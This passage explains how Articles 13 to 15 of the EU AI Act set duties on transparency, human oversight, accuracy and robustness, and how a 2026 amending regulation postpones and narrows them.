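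Article 13 covers the information that the provider, which develops the system, gives to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*).

Article 14 is about the people who supervise the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

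- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer offers some protection against a careless first one, but if both look at the same faulty display, a missing flag can mislead both.

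The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Security measures should address attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to deceive the model. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which could include a "confidence unavailable" message.

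None of the three articles explicitly requires a confidence signal on each output, so a provider could comply in other ways. But if it shows one, displaying 95% confidence for an answer the system rates at 57.5% would be hard to reconcile with the duty to let people interpret the output correctly. The problem would not show up in the declared accuracy, because System B is right 80% of the time whether or not its flags appear.

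Checking compliance with Article 14 is harder than reading the instructions for use. An inspector can easily confirm that a flag appears on the screen, but it is harder to confirm that the person watching it remains aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, addresses this problem. An inspector could plant errors and compare how many the supervisors catch with the display on and with it off.

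The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed Articles 13 to 15, partly because technical standards were late, but left their wording unchanged. They will apply to systems under Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of the original 2 August 2026, and to those under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

The amended Act also narrows the duties for some products. The Commission can limit them where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify when. The duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

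Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool for private employers in November 2027 with its flags switched off by default, and Articles 13 to 15 would not apply until someone significantly changed the tool's design.
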